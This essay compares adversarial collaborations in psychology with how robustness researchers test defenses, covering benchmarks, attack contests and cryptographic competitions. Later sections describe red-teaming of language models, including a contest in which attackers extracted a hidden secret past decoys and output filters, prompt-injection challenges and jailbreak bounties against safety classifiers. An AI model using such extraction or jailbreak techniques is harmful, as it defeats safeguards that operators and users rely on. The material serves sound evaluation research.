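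Ralph Hertwig had a different explanation for some of the later results, in which people estimated how many women like Linda fit each description. The word "and" is ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone in both groups. If participants read "bank tellers and feminists" that way, a high estimate is not a mistake. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out that reading, and predicted that the effect would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording and predicted that the effect would remain. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter and collected the data.

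In the first experiment, participants also estimated the number of high school teachers, as a filler question. Hertwig then proposed a second experiment without filler questions. Kahneman proposed a third with five, in which participants ranked all the descriptions before giving numbers. A different group judged each description. The table gives their average estimates out of 100 women like Linda.

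| Description | First experiment | Second experiment (Hertwig's proposal) | Third experiment (Kahneman's proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With the unambiguous wording, the effect appeared in the first and third experiments, as Kahneman had predicted, and vanished in the second, as Hertwig had predicted. Each follow-up favoured the man who had proposed it, which supports Kahneman's suspicion about how theorists choose experiments. If each had worked alone, they might have published two papers with opposite conclusions.

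Neither man changed his mind, and they wrote separate discussions. Kahneman considered the ambiguity hypothesis conclusively rejected by the first and third experiments. The second had surprised him completely, and he suggested that people think more analytically when they have only one description to judge. He admitted that he had thought of this explanation afterwards, and listed ways to test it. Hertwig pointed out that the filler questions in the third experiment had lowered the estimates for bank tellers but had little effect on those for the combined description, so experimenters could make the effect appear or disappear through their choice of fillers. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes do override the tendency he had described.

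Later evidence has favoured Kahneman on the original question. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). According to a summary of their results, they found a conjunction effect for Linda but not for James, a second fictional character from the 2001 experiments, and no support for the ambiguity hypothesis.

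Several clauses of the protocol seem designed to counter the fifteen-point effect. Participants should look for results that would change their minds, at least to some extent, and say beforehand how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them later. Everyone accepts from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more experiment. An explanation that someone thinks of after seeing the results can then be tested as a new prediction.

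Other clauses deal with practical problems. If the two sides disagree about unpublished data, the first study has to include a replication that both accept. If they still disagree at the end, their joint article includes separate discussions, and the arbiter limits their length. The participants work to deadlines because delays cause conflict. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish and warns editors that requests for major revisions could be impossible to satisfy.

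Mellers and her co-authors presented this as a new method. Locke then told them about his work with Latham and Erez, and they acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that the method was good but not new.

### Kahneman's verdict

Kahneman took part in a third such collaboration, with a group of British economists. All three ended with what he called "messy and incoherent results". This disappointed him at first, but he came to think it both likely and desirable. In each case, both sides had made predictions that failed. People who choose their own tests don't often discover where their theories are weak, and if neither side will concede anyway, it may be best for both to have been wrong.

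He also recommended the practice because participants generally ended up on friendlier terms than they had started, even though he and Hertwig had both badly wanted to win and hadn't entirely trusted each other. Another reason was that he thought a field could make progress without its theorists changing their minds. He followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos in distinguishing theories that improve when researchers revise them to fit surprising results from theories whose revisions only explain those results away. Other people eventually see which kind a theory is, though the theorist may not.

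A later collaboration produced a much clearer result. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that happiness rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Mellers again as referee, Kahneman and Killingsworth reported in 2023 that happiness does level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. According to American Scientist, the original disagreement came from standard statistical practices and assumptions. It probably helped that the two men disagreed about the shape of one relationship rather than about how the mind works.

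Kahneman's most satisfying collaboration, with Gary Klein, involved no experiment. Klein was the leading figure in a group of psychologists who admired expert intuition and largely rejected Kahneman's work on its failures. The two spent six or seven years trying to establish when people should trust an expert's intuition, although colleagues on both sides didn't want them to collaborate. They agreed on three conditions and called their paper "A Failure to Disagree". But Klein still admired experts and Kahneman was still critical of them. Kahneman noticed the difference even in their humor, since Klein enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules leading to stupid mistakes and he enjoyed seeing smug experts fail.

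### A longer collaboration on memory

A single joint study usually rules out neither theory, so some psychologists have worked together for longer. *How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes several years of joint research by three groups with different theories of working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind while doing something else.

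Participants saw or heard a short list of letters, spent ten seconds checking simple sums, and then tried to recall the letters. The researchers first adjusted the difficulty of each task so that every participant got about 80% right on it on its own. They wanted to find out how much worse people would do with both tasks together.

The multicomponent theory holds that separate systems in the brain handle the two tasks, so doing both at once should hardly hurt performance. The time-based resource sharing theory predicts interference, because memories fade unless people rehearse them or refresh them with attention, and the sums take up attention. The embedded-processes theory also predicts interference, because both tasks share a focus of attention that holds only about three items. The researchers preregistered their conflicting predictions for most of the experiments, and two laboratories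 ran each experiment. This table shows which theories fit the main results.

| Result | Multicomponent | Time-based resource sharing | Embedded processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults checked sums about as well while remembering letters | Yes | No | No |
| Young adults remembered fewer letters when they also had to check sums | No | Yes | Yes |
| Older adults were as good as younger ones at giving one task priority | Yes | Yes | No |
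| The cost of combining the tasks grew with age | No | No | Yes |

No theory predicted every result correctly, and the theories that agreed about young adults were not the ones that agreed about ageing. No one switched to a rival theory, but Cowan and colleagues argue that the theories must still become more alike, because all three groups trust the same data and have to account for it. They suspect that any one group, writing up the same results alone, would have presented them as more favourable to its own theory. They also see a drawback to collaborating, since a group working alone might have designed a bolder experiment and argued for a bolder conclusion.

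### The consciousness experiments

The largest adversarial collaboration so far compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is essential to this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's proponents locate the relevant network mainly towards the back of the brain.

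Proponents of the two theories worked with neutral researchers to find predictions on which the theories differ. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results appeared. It specified what would count as a pass or a failure and how to interpret each outcome. The proponents had no part in collecting or analysing the data. Kahneman had heard that some of them found giving up control quite disconcerting.

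*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They used two kinds of scanner and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

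Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, as the workspace updated its contents. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. The researchers did find it at ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. They could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but mostly not which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see this.

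Integrated information theory did better on timing. Activity at 25 of the 657 electrodes towards the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown. But the theory also predicted that visual areas there would stay synchronized for as long as someone saw the picture, and the researchers found only brief synchrony, at the wrong frequencies. They had few electrodes in some of the relevant areas, so this result is less certain than the absence of the prefrontal burst.

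Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence. They explained what the results meant under the agreed criteria, and proponents of each theory added their own interpretations. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, so the experiments tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs. The researchers acknowledged that theorists could respond to unfavorable results by revising those claims and keeping the core.

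Kahneman predicted that the theorists would break their promise to take unwelcome results seriously, but that seems too harsh, or at least premature. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, notes that workspace proponents have since published their own reading of the data, but also argues that the measurements deserve as much scrutiny as the theories.

The agreement did little to calm people who had not signed it. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the wider debate as acrimonious at times, with a particularly low point in 2023. That year, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. An agreement between two camps on what a result would mean can't make the rest of the field accept that both theories deserved testing.

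The project also took seven years, according to the Cogitate Consortium, from a first meeting in Seattle in March 2018 to publication in April 2025. It was one of five large collaborations on consciousness for which the Templeton Foundation set aside $20 million in total. The next round is under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

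### What participants report

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, and only Isch and colleagues have attempted a systematic survey. They searched for published adversarial collaborations and contacted all 87 people involved in the 18 projects they identified. Twenty-nine replied, representing 13 projects.

About 34% of the respondents said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. No respondent thought the results had favoured the other side. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Isch, Tetlock and Clark know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. They offer two plausible explanations. The results may really have been mixed, as the arbiters tended to think, or people may interpret even a jointly designed study in their own favour.

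The respondents were more positive about the experience itself. Most had found it harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long, but when asked about conflict, they most often said there had been none. Most rated the resulting work above their other research, and nobody rated it below. All but two said they would do it again, although nine of those would want the right partner or question. One respondent who had also tried the usual exchange of article, comment and reply had found that exchange much more confrontational and less constructive.

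These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Every respondent came from a project that had led to a publication or nearly had. Isch and colleagues knew of one collaboration that had broken down, with the two sides publishing separately, but nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The respondents were also judging their own work, and there was no comparison group. Without knowing how many scholars change their views after an ordinary critique, it is hard to tell whether a third is a lot. *Teams of Rivals* still calls for studies of whether adversarial collaborations produce more valid and reliable results.

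### Whether replicators should consult the original author

Kahneman wanted to extend the principle to replications, which researchers often carry out without the original author's help. In *A New Etiquette for Replication* (2014), Kahneman called this bad science as well as bad manners, and proposed four rules:

1. Before collecting data, the replicator sends the author a detailed plan, including the computer programs and, where relevant, a video of the procedure.
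2. The author has a limited time, perhaps a month, to suggest changes.
3. The replicator may reject the suggestions but has to explain why.
4. The whole correspondence goes on record, so that reviewers can judge whether both sides behaved reasonably.

His main argument was that descriptions of methods in psychology leave out too much. For example, researchers often paraphrase their instructions to participants, although the exact wording and even the font can affect the results. A study's authors are more likely than anyone else to know which details matter. They also have more to lose, because even a rumour of a failed replication damages their reputation, and few people start by suspecting that the replicator made a mistake.

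Critics answered that a method section should contain everything another researcher needs, so that nobody has to consult the author. Kahneman found this attitude shocking. Gelman (2014), taking a milder position, welcomed collaboration but argued that nobody should require it. Reviewers criticize papers before publication without contacting the authors or visiting their laboratories, and he thought people who criticize them after publication should be equally free. Zwaan (2014) thought that replicators treat a published study as public property, while their opponents treat it a little like a work of art, which belongs to its author.

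Authors may not want to be consulted about replications of their work. An essay on the University of Cambridge's psychology website, written from the point of view of an author whose work others want to replicate, describes the choice of whether to help as a trap. If authors help, they have confirmed the method, so a failed replication will count even more heavily against them, but if they refuse, their refusal may be made public.

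There is evidence for both positions. Differences in instructions explained the dispute between Latham and Erez, which supports Kahneman's point about missing details. So does an episode from the first Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological studies in 36 samples. The team had merged a two-step question from one study into a single step. Someone noticed this only after publication, and a further experiment showed that the change had made the effect larger.

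In the same project, however, an original author's advice turned out not to matter. Norbert Schwarz helped show in the 1980s that people report watching more television when the answer scale offers higher numbers. He and Fritz Strack advised the Many Labs team to update the scale, since Americans in 2013 watched far more television than Germans had in 1983. The team kept the old numbers and found an effect of 0.51 standard deviations, almost exactly the original 0.50.

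Consulting the original authors also didn't guarantee agreement about what a failed replication would mean. Another group had reported that seeing an American flag moved people's views towards the Republican Party. They helped the replication team match their original materials, but the effect did not appear. The original group accepted that the result had not replicated, but argued that the study was not really a direct replication, because the political climate had changed since 2009 and other questions in the session had mentioned the United States. The replication team replied that the effect was also absent among the 421 people who saw the flag question first.

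Kahneman's own experience shows how deferring to authors can go wrong. A former student once told him that she wanted to repeat a famous experiment in which people walked more slowly after being made to think about old age. He advised her not to try, saying that she would fail, as he would, because they both lacked the original author's special skill at such experiments. He later considered this a mistake. If only the author can make an experiment work, no one else's failure can count against it.

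Gelman's position seems more reasonable. Consulting an author is useful when the published method is incomplete, but requiring it gives every author an excuse to dismiss a failed replication. Consultation also becomes less necessary as researchers publish more of what they did, and an outsider has little to ask about a defense whose code and trained model are available.

### When joint design was useful

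In each successful case, the results were ambiguous enough for competent people to read them differently. Latham and Erez each had experiments that supported their view, and so did Kahneman and Killingsworth. More experiments designed by one side would not have helped much, because the disagreement came from how each side did its research.

Joint design also made sense when data were hard to collect. Few laboratories can record from inside the skulls of dozens of patients, and researchers who spend seven years on an experiment don't want the other side to object afterward that it used the wrong pictures. Agreeing in advance matters less when a test is easy to run, because a critic can run another.

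Finally, both sides had theories that made predictions. The memory researchers could learn from every result because each one contradicted at least one of their theories. If one side has only doubts, a joint study can test the other side's claim, but it can't show that everyone was partly wrong, as the memory experiments did.

Tetlock expects the method to be most useful in the "murky middle", where conditions for testing a theory are less than ideal but not hopeless. Isch and colleagues recommend it for well-defined disagreements between people of suitable temperament, rather than for all of science. Even *Teams of Rivals*, which is more enthusiastic than either, makes an exception to its claim that no single study in the social sciences can refute a theory, since a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. A valid adversarial example is evidence of the same kind, and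 an attacker can look for one without a rival theory or seven years of funding.

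## The case for shared rules without partnership: guidelines, benchmarks and contests

Defenders and attackers may not need to negotiate each test from scratch, as the psychologists had to. They can work separately and still agree on the result if, before starting, both accept the same rules for how much an attacker may change, which version of a defense is tested and what counts as success.

Some of the rules robustness researchers share are guidelines for evaluating a defense. Others come from benchmarks, which run the same attacks on every defense, or from contests, in which strangers attack defenses for money or prestige.

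### Advice from both sides

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues came from people who built defenses and people who broke them. Carlini and Athalye were known for their attacks. Two of their co-authors, Aleksander Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, had helped develop the version of adversarial training that Athalye's team could not push below its claimed accuracy. The nine authors put the source text online, invited other researchers to improve it, and left the author list open.

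The guidelines require attackers to respect the stated threat model and defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own defense. Defenders may keep a secret from the attacker, as cryptographers do with a key, but only if the secret is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the model.

A checklist helps readers spot faulty evaluations. For example, readers can check that an attack succeeds more often when it can make larger changes to the input, and that very large changes reduce the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Carlini and his co-authors included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have exposed.

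Nobody enforces these guidelines. Defenders still choose and run the attacks, and reviewers decide whether they did it properly. Even perfect compliance would not prove much. The paper calls its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and the first item on its list of severe flaws warns against following the list mindlessly. It adds that some useless defenses would probably pass every item, and that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not.

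Later papers tended to adopt the guidelines' procedures without producing reliable evaluations. By 2020 nearly every defense paper included an adaptive attack, as the guidelines recommend, but Tramèr's team still broke all thirteen defenses it chose. As late as 2024, Sabre neglected some of the simplest checks. Still, Carlini could point to the guidelines as a published standard instead of having to invent one.

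### A referee that got the tests wrong

If nobody can rely on defenders to attack their own work properly, a third party could test every defense in the same way. Ling and colleagues tried this with DEEPSEC, which they presented at a leading security conference in 2019. They rewrote many published attacks and defenses to work together on the platform. At the same conference, Carlini called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*.

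Some of DEEPSEC's code was wrong. Carlini checked four attacks and one defense, and found a significant flaw in every one. DEEPSEC's version of the one-step attack from the panda example fooled a classifier of handwritten digits 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's own version fooled the same model 66% of the time. DEEPSEC's version of PGD succeeded in 82.4% of cases where earlier researchers had reached 100%. Ling and colleagues had also weakened adversarial training by mixing ordinary images in with the adversarial ones, using a smaller network, and stopping after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. They then ranked it below a cruder method, contrary to earlier findings.

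Better code would not have solved the other problems. Ling and colleagues created adversarial examples for an undefended model, then tested the defended models on the same images. This tests whether an attack carries over from one model to another, but it gives little evidence of how a defense would hold up against a direct attack.

DEEPSEC also averaged each defense's results across attacks, even when the attacks belonged to different threat models. Carlini explained that a score of 60% means an attacker who picks a threat model at random, and then one of its attacks at random, will fail 60% of the time, though no real attacker would choose an attack this way.

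The kind of average matters even within one threat model. Let $s_{i,a}$ equal 1 if a model labels image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, for $n$ images and a set $A$ of attacks. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}s_{i,a}\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{i,a}\;\le\;\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{i,a}.$$

On the left, the attacker uses whichever attack works on each image, and this is the score the guidelines recommend. In the middle, the attacker uses the single attack that works best across all the images. On the right, the attacker picks an attack at random. If a defense stops nine attacks completely but a tenth fools it every time, the right-hand score is 90% and the other two are 0%.

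DEEPSEC also tuned some detectors separately for each attack. In a draft of his critique, Carlini objected that the defender has to commit to a defense first, and the attacker then tries to get past it. A real defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so a fair test has to fix the detector's settings in advance.

An adversarial collaboration might have prevented some of these errors. The inventors of adversarial training would surely have objected to the small network and the short training run before publication. But Ling and colleagues had released their code, so Carlini could find the errors without their help.

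### A fixed set of attacks

*RobustBench* appeared the following year. The researchers who set its rules worked at the University of Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and had read Carlini's critique. They fixed ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Defenders have to describe their method in a public paper and hand over the trained model, and the organizers then run AutoAttack on it.

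AutoAttack consists of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed on, so the final score is the strictest of the three averages above. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a defender can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

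Because a fixed attack can't adapt to a defense, RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimization procedure every time they classify an image. The version of Sabre that rounded its inputs would not have qualified. The organizers argue that the excluded features usually obstruct attacks without adding much robustness. They concede that excluding these models to get reliable scores may bias the leaderboard.

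AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that qualifies. The designers of k-Winners Take All, one of the defenses that Tramèr's team broke, had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for one version. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. The organizers noticed that Square Attack had lowered accuracy much more than the attacks that use gradients, which the 2019 guidelines list as a warning sign. They ran Square Attack again from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2%.

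The organizers therefore treat AutoAttack as a first test. They invite outsiders to send in adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy anyone has measured. An earlier website, RobustML, had relied on outsiders alone, and too few sent anything.

By April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The original adversarially trained model scored 44.04%, only a little below the 47% that Athalye's team measured in 2018, so the defense has held up well. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard had no entries from after 2024.

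Three entries illustrate how a fixed test can reward the wrong thing. In each case, researchers added a component to a model already on the leaderboard. One component, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in the values inside a network. Another, a neural ODE block, computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Addition | Original model | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under an adapted attack |
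|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the current leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

To attack MeanSparse, evaluators replaced the added step with a smoother one while computing gradients, much as Carlini did with Sabre's rounding. For the neural ODE block, they used adversarial examples made for the original model. Nobody has tailored attacks to the original models in the same way, so the small differences between the first and last columns may not mean much. But the gains under AutoAttack disappeared in all three cases. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers who try many ideas and keep whichever scores best will eventually keep one that makes the test's attacks less effective without making the model more robust.

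*RobustBench* has also drawn the opposite complaint, that its attacks are too strong. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack changes images so noticeably at 8/255 that simple detectors catch almost all of them, and the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This objection is weak because AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, as an attacker who knew about them would.

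A better objection is that the norm bound allows some changes that make an image's original label wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the images that had fooled their own model, then the leader. They estimate that people's accuracy would also level off at around 90% because of such mislabeled images. A model could get a perfect score only by giving answers that people reject, so above about 90% the leaderboard's shared rule no longer measures what its participants want to know.

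### Contests with hidden defenses

Contests replace the fixed attacks with attacks written by competing teams. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes an early one that Google Brain organized for NIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2017. Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran every attack on 5,000 images that nobody had seen before. They chose an ε between 4/255 and 16/255 for each batch and moved any image that went outside the bound back inside it. Then they ran every defense on the resulting images and counted the correct labels.

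These rules left the teams little to argue about. A bug like the one in the attack on Stanislav Fort's defense could not have affected the score here.

The final round had 107 defenses and 156 attacks. A team from Tsinghua University won the prize for defense and both prizes for attacks. Its defense labelled 95.3% of the images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the most effective attack against it. The defense with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, finished 24th. Kurakin and colleagues awarded the prizes based on average scores and calculated the worst-case scores only after the competition.

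The attackers had also been unable to see or query the defenses. The winning defense used a neural network to remove adversarial noise from an image before classifying it. The team later published the method, code and trained model. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then ran unmodified PGD on the whole system and reduced its accuracy to 0% at an ε of 4/255.

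This didn't contradict the contest result, because the contest assumed a much weaker attacker. The difference is easy to miss, though, since the defenders had called their own tests "white-box". That term normally means that the attacker knows everything about the model, but their attacker didn't know about the noise remover. They acknowledged that these were really "oblivious" attacks, a term from an earlier paper by Carlini and David Wagner. Carlini and Wagner had considered oblivious attackers only to show that some defenses failed even against them. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues note that he and Wagner regret not making this explicit.

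Other organizers let attackers see more. In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, attackers targeted the five leading models, which stayed frozen for two weeks at a time, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (2021) describes a contest that year in which Tsinghua University and the Alibaba Security group asked for attacks that use full knowledge of the model, then built a new benchmark from the results. Mądry's group ran a contest to attack its own MNIST defense. It published the training code and promised to reveal the model's weights after two months of attacks, according to a copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

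### Ninety days without a mistake

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the contest with the strictest rules, though it seems never to have taken place. Defenders would build a model to tell birds from bicycles. The model could decline to answer when unsure, but it would have to answer at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures, and get those right. Attackers would receive the code and the trained model and could submit any picture, with no norm bound, and a single confident mistake would eliminate the defense.

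Without a norm bound, someone has to decide what each picture shows. At least three people would look at each picture, and the attack would count only if all of them were certain. Defenders who disagreed could appeal to a review board. Its members could not win prizes and had to step aside if they had a conflict of interest, such as having recently written a paper with a contestant. The board would have done part of the job of Kahneman's arbiter without requiring the two sides to speak to each other.

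The organizers planned to publish new attacks every week, and any new defense would first have to withstand all earlier attacks. Half the prize money would go to the first defense to survive for 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

They began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks. To show why this wouldn't be enough, they published a defense of their own that they considered uninteresting. It added random noise to each picture and reported every answer with complete certainty. Those two steps took a few lines of code and completely stopped two of the three attacks without making the model more robust.

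In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defense that scored 100% against all the warm-up attacks, one of which Uesato had helped to invent. The organizers wrote on the project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Nobody has changed the code since September 2020, according to Good First Issue's page *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. It is still unknown whether the defense would have lasted 90 days.

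### Hiding a secret from the attackers

Contests involving language models can use a much simpler test of success. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe one in which the organizers hid a six-character secret in a model's instructions. Defenders could add their own instructions and two filters that altered the model's output. A model that refuses every request would never leak the secret, so the organizers also checked that each defended model could still do ordinary tasks. They accepted 44 of the 72 defenses.

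The attacks began only after that. Attackers could first practise on each defense as much as they liked, with a new secret each time. The organizers then fixed the secret and limited the number of attempts. An attack succeeded if the attacker submitted the correct six-character secret, so nobody had to judge whether an output was harmful.

Each of the 44 defenses leaked its secret at least once. Yet only about 4% of the 137,063 conversations succeeded, so averaging over conversations would have made the defenses look very good.

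Some teams both defended and attacked, and two of them finished in the top three on both sides. Participants correctly guessed that other teams would build defenses much like their own. The winning defenders planted decoy secrets, so attackers extracted the decoys first and then told the model to ignore them. Several defenses changed the capitalization of the output to corrupt any secret that leaked. One team responded by having the model write out a word for each character and repeat it three times for a digit, four times for a lowercase letter and five times for a capital. A fixed set of attacks would probably not have included this one.

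Contests may also help with the shortage of people willing to attack defenses. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 370,724 attempts to get past the company's defenses against prompt injection. The 621 registered participants competed for a prize pool of just $10,000.

### When the defender writes the rules

Anthropic has run contests on a defense it designed for its own models. According to The Decoder, the company wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, used it to generate artificial examples, and trained classifiers on them to recognize suspicious inputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company then gave outsiders ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to all ten. About 180 people spent an estimated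 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none of them succeeded.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this criterion. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap, but Anthropic's rules counted it as a failure. Anthropic had a reason for the rule. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that the company's researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they could help non-experts carry out complex scientific processes. The contest therefore tested a meaningful claim, though a narrower one than "nobody can jailbreak this model".

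Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to an unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, the defense held for five days. Four of the 339 active participants eventually got through all eight levels, and Anthropic decided that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. Because the company had said in advance what it was looking for, it would have had difficulty dismissing the result.

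A successor has done better so far. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers report that more than 1,700 hours of attacks never produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. But a prototype of the first system had also survived about 3,000 hours, and a larger group then found a universal jailbreak in the public version within a week. The number of different people attacking a system may matter more than the number of hours they spend.

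### How cryptographers do it

Cryptographers have used shared rules on a larger scale and for higher stakes. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption and digital signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Each team had to publish a complete specification and working code, and to claim a specific level of security. NIST accepted 69 candidates for the first round, and anyone could attack them. After each round, NIST dropped some candidates and let the remaining teams amend their designs.

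This arrangement solves a problem that the other contests don't address. A team can repair a flaw in its design, but only in public and at an agreed time, so everyone knows which version is under attack. Sabre, by contrast, kept changing while Carlini was breaking it.

One of the candidates, SIKE, lasted almost five years. In July 2022 NIST selected four other schemes for standardization and kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core. They relied on a 1997 theorem that nobody had thought to use against SIKE. Its designers accepted that the scheme was insecure.

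SIKE's long record without a break had proved very little about its security, just as failed attacks prove little about an image classifier's robustness. The competition still worked, because SIKE was broken before NIST made it a standard. NIST's rules specified what a scheme had to withstand and let attackers use any method. If NIST had scored the candidates with a fixed set of attacks, as AutoAttack scores classifiers, SIKE would have kept its score until someone updated the set.

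Robustness researchers can't simply copy cryptography's contests. Governments and companies were going to use the winning schemes, so cryptographers had good reasons to spend years attacking them, but hardly anyone depends on a better classifier for CIFAR-10. The defenses are also much weaker. A cipher that revealed a quarter of its messages would have been eliminated in the first round, while the best model on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of the test images.

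### What to fix in advance

Agreeing in advance on the defense, the threat model and what counts as success seems to take little effort. It prevents defenders from changing their claim after a successful attack, and attackers from winning by exceeding the threat model's bounds. It also achieves part of what Kahneman wanted from a written agreement, since both sides know which results would count against them.

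Using a fixed set of attacks is riskier. It makes scores comparable and exposes weak defenses with little effort, and a defense's failure against a fixed attack is conclusive. But a defense that passes may only have interfered with the test, as MeanSparse and the bird-or-bicycle trick did. Organizers can reduce this problem by letting outsiders add attacks, if outsiders are willing to do the work. A prize makes that more likely, but someone has to fund it.

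Shared rules also bind only those who take part. A defender whose model doesn't qualify for RobustBench, or who would rather not enter a contest, can still publish a paper that tests the defense only against attacks the defender chose. If a critic breaks the defense with a different test, the defender can reply that the paper's claim never covered it. That reply would be harder to make if the defender had helped design the critic's test as a partner.

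## When the break itself is disputed: unclear threat models and judgments of harm

People who build defenses for image classifiers rarely argue that a break falls outside what they claimed. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defenses Tramèr and his co-authors broke in 2020 accepted the result. The attackers had numerical bounds to stay within, undisputed labels, and the defenders' own code.

Researchers now also try to protect things that are harder to define, such as a language model's refusal to help with a crime or an artist's style. Defenders and attackers can then agree on what an attacker did and still disagree about whether the attack broke the defense.

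### Four grounds for contesting a break

A defender who accepts that an attack happened as described can still object on four grounds:

1. It lies outside the threat model. The attacker knew or changed something that the defender had ruled out.
2. It spends too much. The attacker needed more attempts, computing power or skill than the defender had allowed for.
3. It does not count as success. The attacker got a result, but not the harm that the defender set out to prevent.
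4. It hit the wrong system. The attacker tested an old version, a reconstruction, or settings that nobody uses.

For an image classifier with a norm bound, anyone who has the images and the released model can quickly check three of these objections. The fourth, that the attack takes too much computation, is irrelevant because robust accuracy covers every permitted change, however long it took to find.

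Whether each objection is fair or an excuse usually depends on what the defender said beforehand. A defender who promised that a model would withstand 100 attempts can fairly dismiss an attack that needed 10,000, but not if the promise was only that the model resists jailbreaks.

### How one attack can have two success rates

Suppose an attack on a language model succeeds on 2% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that $k$ tries all fail is $0.98^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

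$$P(k)=1-0.98^k .$$

For 100 tries, this comes to about 87%. The defender can report an attack success rate of 2% and the attacker 87%, and both are right, because the defender counts attempts while the attacker counts targets and allows 100 attempts on each.

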